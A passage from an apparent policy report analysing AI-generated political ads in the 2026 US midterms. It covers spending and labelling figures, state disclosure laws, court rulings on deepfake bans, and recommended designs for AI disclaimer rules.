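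Travis Ridout, one of the project's directors, attributes the Republican lead to the party's more favourable view of AI. In *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026), he says Republican voters are more likely to react neutrally or well to such ads. The difference in attitudes is not huge. In polling reported by FiftyPlusOne, 22% of Republicans called AI mostly good and 27% mostly bad. Republican consultants are also more likely than Democratic ones to use AI every day, which may matter as much as voters' views. Greenwood reports that 83% of all consultants used AI at least weekly in 2026, up from 59% a year earlier, so the 59% given for 2026 in the previous section appears to be the 2025 figure.

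### Where the $187 million figure comes from

Most readers learned of the post-election total second-hand. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026), a two-sentence Nieman Lab item, credits the journalism institute Poynter and its reporter Loreben Tuquero but does not identify who counted the ads.

The $187 million figure most likely comes from the Wesleyan Media Project. The project found less than $50,000 of AI ad spending in 2024, and $187 million is more than 3,740 times that. That ratio fits the item's claim that spending was more than 3,000 times the 2024 level, so the count seems to use the project's baseline. This is an inference, and a different tracker could have used the same baseline.

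Deck's statement that 90% of the *ads* came from Republican-affiliated groups is probably a mistake for 90% of the *spending*. In October, Republicans had paid for 81% of the 220 ads, leaving about 42 from everyone else. To reach 90%, the list would have had to grow to about 420 ads in the last weeks of the campaign, with every new ad coming from Republicans. Their share of spending was already 88% in October, so it had to rise only two points.

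The comparison with 2024 also exaggerates the growth. The project described its May count as a new line of analysis, so nobody had looked for AI ads in 2024 as systematically as its staff did in 2026. The number of AI ads certainly rose, but the multiple of 3,000 is unreliable.

### Why the labelling rate fell from 48% to 27%

Sponsors may have become less willing to label their ads as the election approached. About 51 of the 164 ads on the project's September list had a disclaimer, compared with about 59 of the 220 on its October list. If the October list is the September list with additions, only eight to ten of the 56 added ads had one, or roughly one in six.

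A change in how the researchers found ads could produce the same pattern. In May they relied on news reports, a search for ads with AI disclaimers, and watching for deepfakes. Their staff had only just begun to check ads. Michael Franz, another of the project's directors, said at the time that they caught obvious deepfakes, such as a Maine ad in which Barack Obama pats a Republican candidate on the back, but missed less obvious uses. By September the list also included ads that staff had flagged as probably containing AI and the team had confirmed.

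An ad with a disclaimer announces itself to anyone searching for disclaimers. An AI-made crowd scene without one may look like stock footage. The measured labelling rate is therefore too high, and a simple formula gives a sense of how much:

odds that a *listed* ad is labelled = odds that *any* AI ad is labelled × (chance of finding a labelled ad ÷ chance of finding an unlabelled one).

If the researchers were three times as likely to find a labelled ad as an unlabelled one in October, the listed rate of 27% would correspond to a true rate of about 11%. The listed rate of 48% in May would also correspond to about 11% if they were seven and a half times as likely to find labelled ads then, when they had almost no way to find ads except by their labels. In that case, sponsors' behaviour might not have changed between the two dates.

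The true labelling rates are unknown. The project says its lists are an undercount, and the ads it misses are mostly unlabelled, so 27% is best treated as an upper limit on the labelling rate. The fall since May is not good evidence about sponsors.

### Labelling and compliance

Many of the unlabelled ads were legal. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, attribute the missing disclosures to differing state laws. Some of the 34 states where the ads ran have no AI disclosure rule, and most rules cover only deceptive depictions or only the last months of a campaign.

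To measure compliance, a researcher would have to check whether state law required a disclaimer on each ad. About 59 of the 220 ads in October had one, but the compliance rate depends on which ads legally needed one. If the law required disclaimers on 80 ads, including all 59 that had them, compliance would be 74%. If 20 of the 59 disclaimers were voluntary and the law still required 80, it would be 49%. If the law required disclaimers on 150 ads, including all 59 that had them, it would be 39%.

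In September, ads without a disclaimer made up 69% of the list but 78% of the spending. Sponsors had spent an average of about $550,000 on each unlabelled ad and $345,000 on each labelled one. Perhaps sponsors are most reluctant to label the ads they care about most, or perhaps some of the most expensive races were in states without a disclosure rule. Texas has none, and its Senate race was the most expensive in the country until October, when Ohio's overtook it.

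Spending is also a poor measure of how many people saw an ad. Ridout points out that Republicans relied more on outside groups, which pay more for each spot than candidates do. Since Republicans placed most of the AI ads, a dollar spent on those ads probably bought fewer views than a dollar a Democratic candidate spent on advertising.

### Four ads and the laws that applied

Individual cases are more informative than the totals about what a voter saw. The table covers four, from states with quite different rules.

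| Ad | What state law required | What viewers saw | What the state did or could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bruce Blakeman, Republican candidate for governor of New York | A statement that the material "has been manipulated", if it was realistic and false | The payer's name and no AI notice | The law lets a candidate shown in such an ad sue |
| Jonathan Lockwood's AI videos, Oregon | A statement that the material had been manipulated, if it was realistic and false | AI-made videos | Oregon opened an investigation; a court can impose up to $10,000 |
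| Ken Paxton, Republican candidate for the US Senate in Texas | No notice, but a ban on certain deepfakes in the last 30 days | An AI notice that appeared at the 20-second mark | Texas had no disclaimer rule to enforce |
| An outside group's ad about Bridget Brink, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Michigan | An AI notice, if AI had made an image wholly or substantially | No AI notice | Michigan received a complaint |

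Blakeman's ad had the "paid for by" notice that lawmakers have required for decades but lacked the newer AI notice. Campaigns include a payer's name by habit, and a missing one is easy to spot. With an AI notice, somebody must first judge whether the law applies. New York's law applies only if a reasonable viewer would take the material as real and the sponsor knew it was deceptive, so a sponsor who leaves the notice off can argue that the law didn't apply. The candidate shown in the ad then has to decide whether a lawsuit in the middle of a campaign is worth the time, and whether it would only bring the ad more viewers.

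Oregon's law makes a public official responsible for pursuing violations, which helps when the person shown can't afford to sue or doesn't want to. The Lockwood investigation is one of the few signs that any state has used such powers. Oregon's maximum penalty of $10,000 is much larger than Michigan's $250 fine for a first violation, but small compared with what sponsors of the bigger ads spend.

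In Michigan, the group behind the Brink ad denied using AI, so an investigator would have had to prove its use from the finished ad or obtain the working files. Even a clear violation might have gone unpunished, because Brink was running for federal office and the state was not applying its general rule to federal candidates.

Aric Nesbitt's ad about Governor Whitmer and the tractor is a better example of Michigan's rules working. It ended with both kinds of Michigan notice, although the deepfake rule probably didn't apply, because it covers material meant to harm a candidate and Whitmer, who was term-limited, was not on the ballot. Nesbitt therefore seems to have given a more explicit notice than the law required, though the ad was so absurd that few viewers are likely to have needed it.

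### The Talarico ads in Texas

James Talarico, the Democratic candidate in the Texas Senate race, was one of the most frequently deepfaked politicians of the campaign. His opponent, a party committee and a nonprofit all sponsored deepfakes of him.

The party committee, the National Republican Senatorial Committee, ran an ad in which an AI-made Talarico spoke to the camera, reciting social media posts the real Talarico had written years earlier and adding approving remarks such as "So true." According to The Express Tribune (2026), the words "AI-generated" appeared in the lower right-hand corner in type that was easy to miss.

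No wording that the states have tried fits this ad well. The posts were genuine, but the performance and the approving remarks were not. A viewer who read "AI-generated" could wrongly conclude that Talarico had never written the posts, and a notice that the speech "did not occur" would make that mistake even more likely. A viewer who missed the notice would think that he had said all of it on camera. An accurate notice would have needed more than two words in a corner of the screen, because it would have had to distinguish the real posts from the fabricated performance and remarks.

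An AI-generated ad from the nonprofit Citizens for Sanity showed Talarico in a dress like Julie Andrews's in *The Sound of Music*, singing a parody of "My Favorite Things" about transgender children. *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026) reports that people viewed the ad online millions of times. Hardly anyone can have taken it for a real performance. It likely made Talarico look ridiculous and gave viewers a distorted idea of his positions, and an AI disclaimer corrects neither.

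In early September, Paxton's campaign posted an ad on X in which an AI-generated Talarico writes in a Bible with a crayon and delivers an invented monologue on God and gender. Texas bans deepfakes close to an election, but the ban did not begin to apply until about four weeks later. A bill to require AI disclosure in political ads passed the Texas House in 2025 but never became law, so the campaign did not have to label the ad. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that candidates were using AI to mock their opponents as early as the spring primaries.

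At least one Paxton ad about Talarico carried an AI notice, at the 20-second mark. Participants in Jost's eye-tracking study spent an average of 14 seconds on the political ad in their feed. If people watching Paxton's ad on their phones behaved similarly, most had moved on before the notice appeared, though the ad would still qualify as labelled in the Wesleyan count. The delay would matter less on television, where viewers mostly sit through ads.

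Talarico, who won the election, answered the Bible ad with a video in which he said he had tried to ban AI deepfakes through legislation "because they are misleading".

### Videos that supporters made

Supporters made and posted some of the campaign's AI videos, and candidates shared the ones they liked. A candidate who does this gets a free ad and can point out that somebody else made it.

Axios cites cartoonish AI ads for Spencer Pratt, a television personality who ran for mayor of Los Angeles, as an example of material less deceptive than a realistic deepfake. The AI videos promoting him had no AI label. According to FiftyPlusOne, California law may not have required one, because most state rules target realistic depictions and viewers are unlikely to mistake a cartoon for real footage.

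A realistic video is harder to excuse, but state rules are still hard to apply to it. Michigan's general rule doesn't cover free posts, and its deepfake rule covers only people who know the material is false. Florida charges the person named in an ad's sponsor disclaimer, and a supporter's post has no such disclaimer.

The problem resembles the one with paid influencers, whose posts also look like ordinary users' opinions. Enforcement is even harder here because there is no payment for investigators to find.

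These videos are also mostly missing from the counts, because the Wesleyan Media Project takes its spending figures from AdImpact, which tracks paid advertising. If free posts carry labels less often than paid ads, as seems likely, the labelling rate for all the AI-made campaign material that voters saw was lower than the rate for ads. The gap could be wide in a race like the one in Texas, where Paxton's campaign paid for only $0.67 million of the $96 million of advertising between 28 September and 11 October. His own AI videos probably reached people largely through free sharing and news coverage.

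### Complaints and fines

Enforcement was sparse. By July 2026, Michigan had received only one complaint about a missing AI notice, which concerned the Brink ad. No national body collects data on complaints, fines or decisions under the state laws, so the national totals and the average time to a decision are unknown. The FEC could not step in because it had no quorum and no AI disclaimer rule.

A low number of complaints more likely means that few people knew they could complain, or could tell that an unlabelled ad contained AI, than that sponsors mostly obeyed. Widespread compliance is hard to reconcile with the labelling rate, even allowing for all the ads that needed no label. The candidate shown in a fabricated scene and the candidate's staff are best placed to notice it, and they may prefer to answer it publicly, as Talarico did, than to wait for an official.

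The fines are also very small compared with spending on the ads. By September, sponsors had spent an average of $550,000 on each unlabelled ad. Michigan's $250 fine is less than 0.05% of that, and Oregon's maximum of $10,000 is about 2%. In the earlier example based on Wu and colleagues' model, with a 10% chance of detection, the fine had to be at least 1.64 times the ad's value. That comes to about $900,000 if an ad is worth what the sponsor spent on it.

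Complaints about unlabelled deepfakes may become rarer. Javaid (2026), in *Postmortem of AI ads*, reports that the data AI companies gathered during this campaign will help sponsors show future ads to very narrow audiences. A deepfake that only a few thousand sympathetic voters see is less likely to reach anyone who would object.

### Predictions that held

Sponsors mostly left the AI label off, as the theory predicted they would when detection is weak and fines are small. The evidence fits that prediction but isn't strong proof, since nobody has separated the ads that needed a notice from those that didn't.

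The labels that did appear were often easy to miss. Research on sponsor notices found that people overlook small text that blends into its surroundings, and the Republican committee's label was two words in a corner. As with "paid for by" notices, a sponsor who must include a label, or chooses to, has no reason to make it conspicuous unless the rule specifies its size, position and duration.

Enforcement also went much as the record of sponsor disclaimers suggested. Regulators relied on complaints, and the Michigan case depended on jurisdiction and proof. A gap appeared between paid ads and free posts, as the influencer cases had implied it would.

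### Predictions that failed

The model of disclosure implies that a sponsor would never label a deceptive deepfake, because the label would destroy its value. Yet both the Republican committee and Paxton's campaign labelled AI-made footage of Talarico, in a state that didn't require it. Platform rules and lawyers' caution about other states' laws may have played a part, but the simplest explanation is that sponsors lose little by labelling. The model assumes that viewers see every label. If nine viewers in ten miss the label, the ad keeps most of its value and the sponsor can still say it was open about using AI.

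The disclaimers may also have done little to weaken the ads because the ads didn't depend on being believed. A fake confession won't persuade viewers who know it is fake, but a clip of an opponent with a crayon and a Bible is closer to a caricature, and viewers may enjoy it or take offense whether or not they read the notice. Experiments on AI labels have mostly tested material that works by looking real, so they may overstate the effect of a label on this kind of ad.

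In Texas, Paxton attached his own name to the Bible ad, contrary to the expectation that outside groups would make the most deceptive deepfakes while candidates kept their distance. In the experiments, candidates face a backlash for attacking and unknown groups mostly don't, but Paxton either didn't expect one or thought the attention was worth it. The published counts don't divide AI ads by type of sponsor, so Texas may be unusual. In the Kentucky primary, the two biggest-spending groups both used fabricated scenes.

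Two of the year's best-known deepfakes ran well before the 30-day window in Texas law. The Republican committee's ad was running by May and Paxton's Bible ad by early September. It had also seemed unlikely that sponsors would exploit the time limits in state laws much, since a fabricated clip should do the most damage late in a campaign. The dates don't show that either sponsor was trying to avoid the law, because campaigns often try to define an opponent early, and an attack that works as caricature can succeed even if the opponent has time to reply.

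### What remains untested

Nobody has measured whether voters noticed the AI disclaimers that ran in 2026, so the forecast that about one viewer in ten would notice and remember a small one in a feed hasn't been tested in the field. Nobody has shown whether labels hurt the candidates who used them, either. Brennen's experiment found a small penalty with invented candidates, but comparing real races can't isolate that effect because sponsors chose which ads to label.

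The election results are also weak evidence about persuasion. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reported that after heavy Republican losses, Republican strategists thought campaigns were still learning to use AI. Republicans bought most of the AI ads and did badly, and Talarico won, but a bad year for the party would produce the same result whether its AI ads had helped a little, hurt a little or done nothing. Ridout worries that viewers may absorb a false claim even when they recognise the ad as AI. This matches Clark and Lewandowsky's laboratory findings, but vote totals can't show whether it happened in the campaign.

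The most consequential untested prediction is implied authenticity, the idea that labelling some ads makes people more likely to trust those without labels. A rough estimate from the German experiment was that partial labelling does more good than harm once more than about a sixth of deepfakes carry a label. The listed rate of 27% is above that threshold, but the actual rate could be 11%, which is below it. Both figures cover all AI-made ads, including harmless ones, and the rate for deepfakes alone could be higher or lower. In Marist polling cited by FiftyPlusOne, 85% of Americans expected AI-made political content to spread misinformation about the midterms. People with that expectation may not trust an ad just because it has no label, but no survey tested this.

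Researchers could test the prediction that misleading edits would cluster just below each state's legal threshold by using the 220 ads on Wesleyan's October list. They would record what AI had changed in each ad and compare the changes with the legal definitions in the states where it ran.

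## Design features the evidence supports

Many sponsors in 2026 left AI disclaimers off their ads, and experiments suggest that many viewers miss the disclaimers that appear. A better rule would lead more sponsors to include disclaimers and more viewers to notice them, while staying within what courts allow.

### How many viewers a label reaches

In September 2026, 31% of the AI-made ads on the Wesleyan Media Project's list carried an AI disclaimer. In the New York University experiment, about 63% of participants recalled a notice about AI. If both rates held for the same ads, and labelled ads were viewed as often on average as unlabelled ones, viewers would know that the ad used AI in about 20% of viewings (0.31 × 0.63 ≈ 0.20).

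That figure only illustrates how losses multiply. The two rates come from different ads and different audiences, and both are probably too high for ads in a feed. The rough rates from the eye-tracking research, one feed user in ten for a small notice and three in ten for a conspicuous one, give these results:

| Share of AI ads labelled | Notice in a feed | Viewings that leave a viewer who knows |
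|---|---|---|
| 31% | Small (10% take it in) | 3% |
| 31% | Conspicuous (30% take it in) | 9% |
| 100% | Small | 10% |
| 100% | Conspicuous | 30% |

A conspicuous notice at the current labelling rate would inform about as many people as a small notice with perfect compliance. Lawmakers can set the format directly, while compliance depends on catching offenders, so the format is probably easier to fix. Even with a conspicuous notice and perfect compliance, the viewer would remain unaware in seven viewings out of ten. A rule therefore also has to help journalists and rival campaigns, who can reach voters in other ways.

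### What courts allow

In *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court upheld sponsor disclaimers under a fairly lenient test called exacting scrutiny, which requires a rule to be substantially related to an important public interest. Federal judges have applied a much harder test, strict scrutiny, to laws on election deepfakes. Under strict scrutiny, a state must have a compelling interest and use the least restrictive way to serve it.

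California's 2024 law, AB 2839, banned deceptive AI-made depictions likely to harm a candidate and allowed satire only if it carried a notice. Christopher Kohls, who had posted an AI parody of a Kamala Harris campaign ad, sued. Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California accepted that the state had a compelling interest in protecting elections but found the law unconstitutional (*Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2025). He treated it as viewpoint discrimination because it punished harmful depictions but not flattering ones. He also found the test of harm too vague, since an AI video of a candidate calling for open borders might please some voters and repel others.

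The size of the notice also counted against the law. According to Mealey's *Judge Grants Injunction*, the law required the notice to stay up for the whole video in type at least as large as the largest text on screen. Mendez found that it would often fill the screen, and cited an appeals ruling against a San Francisco rule whose warning would have taken up 20% of each ad. He also wrote that requiring a notice on parody "would kill the joke".

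The decision sets no maximum size for labels. Text at 4% of picture height, the federal minimum for sponsor notices on television, would be far smaller than the text California required. At that height, the disclaimer Michigan requires on deepfakes should fit on two lines and cover about a tenth of the screen. Mendez also declined to strike only the type-size rule and keep the rest of the law, because the remaining law would have required labels on satire but not on other deceptive material. That reasoning leaves some room for a rule that treats all deceptive depictions alike.

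A separate California law, which requires candidates and committees to disclose AI in their ads, remained in place, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024). The 2025 order protects only Kohls and the two other plaintiffs from enforcement of AB 2839. California appealed in September 2025. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta*, a case page from the legal group that represents Kohls, lists briefs up to March 2026 but no decision.

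Hawaii also lost in court. On 30 January 2026, Judge Shanlyn Park struck down its law banning deceptive deepfakes of candidates unless they carried a clearly visible notice (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down*, 2026). Park agreed that the state's interest was compelling, according to *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. But she found the law too broad and thought the notice would change the speakers' message.

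Montana's 2025 law looked more like the disclosure rules in other states. It required a disclaimer on AI-made ads that ran within 60 days of an election and were meant to injure a candidate or party or otherwise deceive a voter (MediaPost, *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules*, 2026). A political committee, Accountability in State Government, had sent mailers showing AI-altered photos of three candidates with pride flags and preferred pronouns added. On 16 September 2026, Judge Susan Watters ruled that the law was probably unconstitutional and barred the state from enforcing it against the committee and its treasurer, Dan Bartel. The committee could then run the AI ads it had planned for the general election (Lutey, *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*, 2026).

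Wiley Rein's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* attributes the losses in California and Hawaii to the lack of a satire exemption. Montana's case suggests that an exemption is not enough, because the text published by the Montana Legislature includes one.

Minnesota bans outright any realistic deepfake of a person that is distributed without their consent within 90 days of an election in order to affect the result. The law is still in force. On 9 February 2026 a federal appeals court refused to suspend it, for reasons that had little to do with free speech. One plaintiff, the state legislator Mary Franson, had waited 16 months to ask for the suspension, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). The other, Kohls, could not sue because the word "parody" in his video's title took it outside the law. In its petition for a rehearing,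 the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026) points out that the title doesn't appear in the video itself, so the word could easily get lost when someone copies the file.

X Corp., the owner of the social network X, has sued Minnesota separately. The state has asked the court to dismiss that case, arguing that X has not shown a credible threat of prosecution, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*. No Minnesota ruling so far has decided whether the ban violates the First Amendment.

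In California, Hawaii and Montana, the judges who reached the free-speech question all ruled against the state. Those cases involved satirists or a committee whose mailers the regulator came to regard as satire. An ordinary campaign attack ad looks more like the advertising in *Citizens United*, and a court might still apply the less demanding test to a rule limited to such ads. But Judge Mendez thought strict scrutiny would apply even to that rule, so a state can't count on the less demanding test.

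### Ratings for eight features

Each rating in the table describes how strong the evidence is that a feature would help voters. "Strong" means several direct findings agree, "moderate" means the support is indirect or comes from few studies, and "weak" means the support is mostly inference. The ratings are judgements, and the reasons for them follow.

| Feature | Evidence | Cost | Legal risk | Main objector |
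|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A trigger limited to political deepfakes | Moderate | Low | Medium | Voters who want every use of AI labelled |
| 2. Wording that says what did not happen | Moderate | Low | Medium | Campaign consultants |
| 3. A notice while the fabricated scene runs | Moderate on timing, weak on exact size | High in very short ads | High if the notice is large | Satirists |
| 4. The payer and top donors beside the AI notice | Weak | Viewers' attention | Low for the payer, higher for donors | Groups with secret donors |
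| 5. A duty that follows the ad | Weak | Medium | High for people who repost | Free-speech groups |
| 6. A public archive and provenance metadata | Moderate for the archive, weak for metadata | High for platforms | Medium | Platforms |
| 7. Decisions within days | Moderate | High for regulators | Medium | Free-speech groups |
| 8. Tests before a notice becomes law | Strong | Low | Lowers it | Lawmakers in a hurry |

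### Which ads need a label

The main argument for requiring labels only on political deepfakes is that a broader rule would penalize honest candidates. In the New York University experiment, notices hurt candidates who had used AI harmlessly, and labeling every AI-made backdrop would do little to help viewers recognize deception. The same participants preferred labels on every use of AI. Such a rule would spare regulators from arguing about what counts as deceptive, but they would have to prove that a sponsor used AI. That is hard when the sponsor denies it, as the group behind the Bridget Brink ad did in Michigan.

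Basing the disclosure requirement on what the ad shows would avoid that difficulty. Brennen and Perault recommend that policy target electoral harms, not technologies. A rule that followed this advice could cover any realistic image, audio or video of an identifiable person saying or doing something they never said or did, whatever tool the sponsor used. The person shown could testify that the event never happened, and nobody would have to obtain a vendor's working files.

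The court rulings suggest leaving out any test of harm or intent to injure. Those tests made the California law vague and one-sided. Without them, the rule would also cover flattering fabrications, such as the Maine ad in which Barack Obama pats a Republican candidate on the back. Leaving them out would reduce the legal risk but not eliminate it, because the rule would still single out speech about elections.

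A narrow trigger leaves out a lot of AI advertising. The Mercury News' *AI-generated content is flooding political campaigns* (2026) describes a July ad in which California's governor, Gavin Newsom, operates a robotic Democratic Party machine that chooses the next governor. Nobody would mistake that for real footage, so leaving it unlabelled does little harm. Leaving out a realistic AI-made riot with no recognisable person in it is more serious. Extending the rule to invented events would cover the riot, but it would also start disputes over whether a generic crowd scene shows an event, and these would affect the harmless ads that the narrow trigger was meant to spare. It seems better to start with recognisable people and add invented events if sponsors shift to them.

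### What the notice says and when it appears

The most useful notice is probably a plain denial, such as "This never happened" or "She did not say this." Wittenberg and colleagues found that the label "manipulated" reduced belief in misleading images more than "AI-generated" did, and a specific deepfake warning removed more than half of a fake confession's influence. The evidence is only moderate because nobody has tested a plain denial on its own.

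A denial also avoids the ambiguous word "manipulated", but a state that wants to teach the public how campaigns use AI would have to add a few words to it.

Some ads need a more exact notice. For the Republican committee's ad in which an AI-made James Talarico recited his real posts, an accurate notice would be "Talarico wrote these posts but did not make this video." A rule could let sponsors write their own notice if it states what they invented, and offer a standard denial that always satisfies the law. This would partly answer the complaint in the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* that Montana compels disclaimers drafted by the government. Some sponsors would write evasive notices, which a regulator would have to reject. Consultants would probably object to such blunt wording, since their own study found that notices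 reduce trust in a candidate.

The findings on timing and prominence conflict. Jost's blue frame greatly improved recall, but most people in the Dutch experiment forgot or missed even a notice in white text on black. Lesenyie found no difference between showing the notice in the first five seconds of an ad and in the last five.

Differences in setting explain most of the conflict. A notice at the end works as well as one at the start for people who watch the whole ad, but people scrolling a feed can leave at any moment, and many had probably left before Ken Paxton's AI notice appeared at the 20-second mark. If the notice is on screen with the fabricated scene, anyone who sees the scene has a chance to see the notice. No study supports a particular type size, so a state that requires very large type takes on legal risk for an unknown benefit.

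Showing the notice only during the fabricated scene also reduces its time on screen. In a 30-second ad with eight seconds of fabricated footage, the notice would run for 27% of the ad, while Florida requires its text to run throughout.

Notices are harder to design for very short ads. Divya Sridhar of BBB National Programs, an industry self-regulation body, points out in *The AI Election Ad Surge* (2026) that a notice designed for television can fail in audio ads, on small phone screens and in six-second videos. Florida's three-second spoken notice would take up half of a six-second video. Industry bodies prefer an icon for sponsor information. Sridhar's *Before the Ad Runs* describes a purple "Political Ad" icon, promoted by the Digital Advertising Alliance, that shows who paid when someone rolls over or clicks it.

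Sridhar presents the icon as an addition to the notices states require, and it should not replace them. In the MediaScience test of product ads, an AI icon informed hardly more people than no label did. The three words "This never happened" would fit in nearly any format.

### Who is behind the ad and who must label it

Naming the payer and the top donors beside the AI notice would tell viewers that a scene is false and who wanted them to believe it. The idea is sensible but almost untested. In one experiment, an attack ad was less effective with a top-donor disclaimer, but the difference could have been due to chance, and nobody has tested such a disclaimer together with an AI notice.

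The payer's name is the legally safest part of a disclaimer, because the Supreme Court has upheld requiring it. A list of donors goes further and takes up viewers' attention. The two-screen Irish notice that Dobber and colleagues tested did not clearly improve people's understanding of the ad, perhaps because it contained too much information. Listing four donors beside a denial could make viewers miss the denial. It would be better to show the payer's name with the denial and put the donors at the end of the ad or on a linked page. Sridhar recommends that such a page also name a responsible person and point to campaign finance records, which would be more useful to reporters than to most voters. If the largest donor is another nonprofit, as it was for Last Best Place PAC in Montana in 2024, neither reporters nor voters will learn much.

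The history of sponsor rules, in which money moved to whoever the rules missed, supports a disclosure duty that applies to an ad no matter who runs it. The case is weaker than it looked before 2026, since Paxton's campaign put its own name on a deepfake. Still, a rule that covers only candidates would encourage outside groups to run such ads instead. A reasonable version would cover whoever pays for the ad, and any candidate or committee that reposts the video from its own account. It would also require vendors to tell the client in writing which scenes they fabricated. This would add only a line to the contract, and a campaign could no longer use the excuse that it never asked.

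Legal risk grows as the duty applies to more people. Mendez objected that California allowed lawsuits for damages against people who merely republished a video. The Minnesota case also raises this issue, because Franson, an elected official, had reposted Kohls's parody.

Platforms are an even worse target for regulation. California's companion law, AB 2655, required large platforms to act against deceptive election content, but Mendez struck it down because Section 230, a federal statute, shields platforms from liability for what users post. In January 2026, California asked an appeals court to reinstate the law, according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*. A rule that leaves out platforms and ordinary users is more likely to survive, but it wouldn't cover a supporter's video that a campaign lets spread without touching it.

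### Records, deadlines and tests

Few voters will look anything up in an ad archive, so its main users are journalists and political rivals. In the Institute for Justice's experiment, participants showed little interest in disclosure data even when it was in front of them. Researchers use archives too, and without Facebook's they could hardly have traced the 121 ads that one anonymous Hungarian page ran for five AI-made videos.

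Existing ad archives lack the most useful information about AI. Facebook's doesn't record whether viewers saw an AI label. Each archive entry should include the ad as it ran, who paid for it, and whether the sponsor declared that it contains a fabricated scene. Researchers could then measure compliance, which nobody could do in 2026.

The main danger is that platforms will stop carrying political ads, as Google and Meta did in the EU when its transparency rules took effect. Washington State already requires companies that sell political ads to keep detailed records of purchasers, costs and targeting. Requiring sponsors to upload their ads to a state website would burden platforms less, but it would miss ads from sponsors who ignore the rule. There is also legal risk, because Mendez cited an appeals court ruling that even a pure transparency measure faces strict scrutiny if it compels noncommercial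 speech.

Less evidence supports provenance metadata. Sridhar lists Colorado and Utah as the states that require it, while Wiley Rein lists Colorado and Washington. Sridhar also warns that sponsor and provenance data can be lost as a file passes between campaigns, agencies and platforms. Metadata may be most valuable to honest sponsors, who could use it to prove that damaging footage is real when the person in it claims AI made it.

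Montana's case shows why regulators need to decide complaints quickly. According to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, the first candidate complained about the mailers on 20 April 2026. The regulator concluded that they were satire on 20 August, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client's AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026). The decision took four months, although the law applies only in the 60 days before an election. The delay also hurt the accused committee, which spent that time under investigation for lawful speech. Judge Watters cited the complaints and the regulator's response in ruling that the committee had good reason to fear enforcement. If the regulator had dismissed the complaints within a week, the state would have had a better chance of avoiding the lawsuit.

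Fast decisions matter for real violations as well. If an ad runs for three weeks and a decision takes five days, a corrective order can still affect about three-quarters of the run. Slow remedies have clearly failed, but nobody has shown that fast ones work, so the evidence for this feature is only moderate. The Hungarian page replaced each finished ad with an identical one within a day, so an order would have to cover copies.

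An official who changes a political ad days before a vote will look like a censor, and free-speech groups will object. That risk would be smaller if only the person shown in the ad could complain, a judge made the decision, and the order added a notice but left the ad running. The limit on who can complain is close to Mendez's suggestion that California limit lawsuits to candidates who had actually suffered harm. The drawback is that staff would be overworked in October and idle for much of the rest of the election cycle.

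Testing has the strongest support of the eight features because experiments on notices have often surprised the researchers who ran them. The hidden-donors disclaimer sounded damning but had almost no effect. Brennen's team expected AI notices to hurt candidates most among the other party's voters and found the reverse. Legislators who choose wording by intuition are unlikely to predict its effects any better.

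Tests are also cheap. Dowling and colleagues paid 2,020 participants 40 cents each, about $800 in all. A state would need roughly 390 people per notice to distinguish one that 40% of people remember from one that 50% remember, so it could compare four notices with fewer than 1,600 people. Participants should include plenty of older voters and see the notices on their own phones, in a realistic feed. The test should measure whether people still believe the fabricated scene, whether they stop believing the ad's true claims, and whether they become too trusting of ads without a notice.

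Testing a notice would also help a state in court, because under strict scrutiny the state carries the burden of proof. Mendez faulted California for offering no substantial evidence that less restrictive methods would fail. A state could compare its notice with a fact-check of the same ad and submit the results as evidence. Most states have no statewide general election before 2028, so lawmakers have time to run such a test. They could also let a regulator set the notice's wording and format and update them when platforms change their layouts.

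### The case for fewer rules and the case for bans

Consultants argue that mandatory notices punish the sponsors who obey. Their foundation found that a notice raised mistrust of an ad with no AI in it, which supports their argument. A narrow trigger answers most of this objection. Free-speech groups would still object, because they think the government shouldn't write any part of a political message. They would rely on defamation suits and other people's replies instead. Mendez largely agreed, citing evidence that crowdsourced tools such as X's Community Notes can label misleading posts at scale.

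Replies work best for candidates who already have an audience. Talarico answered Paxton's Bible ad with his own video and won. Brennen and Perault conclude that political ads probably matter most in small races, which have less advertising and less oversight, and where voters know less about the candidates. A county commissioner in a fake bribery video may have no staff to answer it and no reporter covering the race, and Community Notes don't appear on television or on mailers. A defamation case will usually end long after the vote. For these candidates, a notice inside the ad may be the only correction that reaches the same audience.

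Supporters of bans think labels do too little, and they have good evidence. In Clark and Lewandowsky's experiment, more than a third of the fake confession's influence remained after a specific warning, and 93% of likely voters in the AAPC Foundation's poll found a fabricated video of an opponent unacceptable even with a notice. States United, which is helping Minnesota defend its ban, describes the lawsuit over it in *Kohls v. Ellison*. A district judge in that case read the ban as not covering clearly unbelievable content, such as parody, which makes it narrower than critics suggest.

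Bans are harder to defend legally than labels. They restrict more speech, so they should do worse under a test that requires the least restrictive means. Even EPIC, which filed a brief supporting California, conceded that AB 2839 was broader than laws against impersonating officials.

Mendez did suggest narrower targets, including provably false statements about when, where or how to vote. The 2024 robocalls in which a fake President Biden urged New Hampshire voters not to vote in the primary come close to that category. A ban on false voting information, alongside a labelling rule for fabricated scenes, would apply the strongest remedy to the speech that does the clearest harm and has the least value. It would also leave most deepfakes of candidates legal, which supporters of bans would have to accept.

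### The Blakeman ad

Bruce Blakeman's ad for governor of New York named who paid for it but had no AI notice. Whether New York's law required one depends partly on what his campaign knew.

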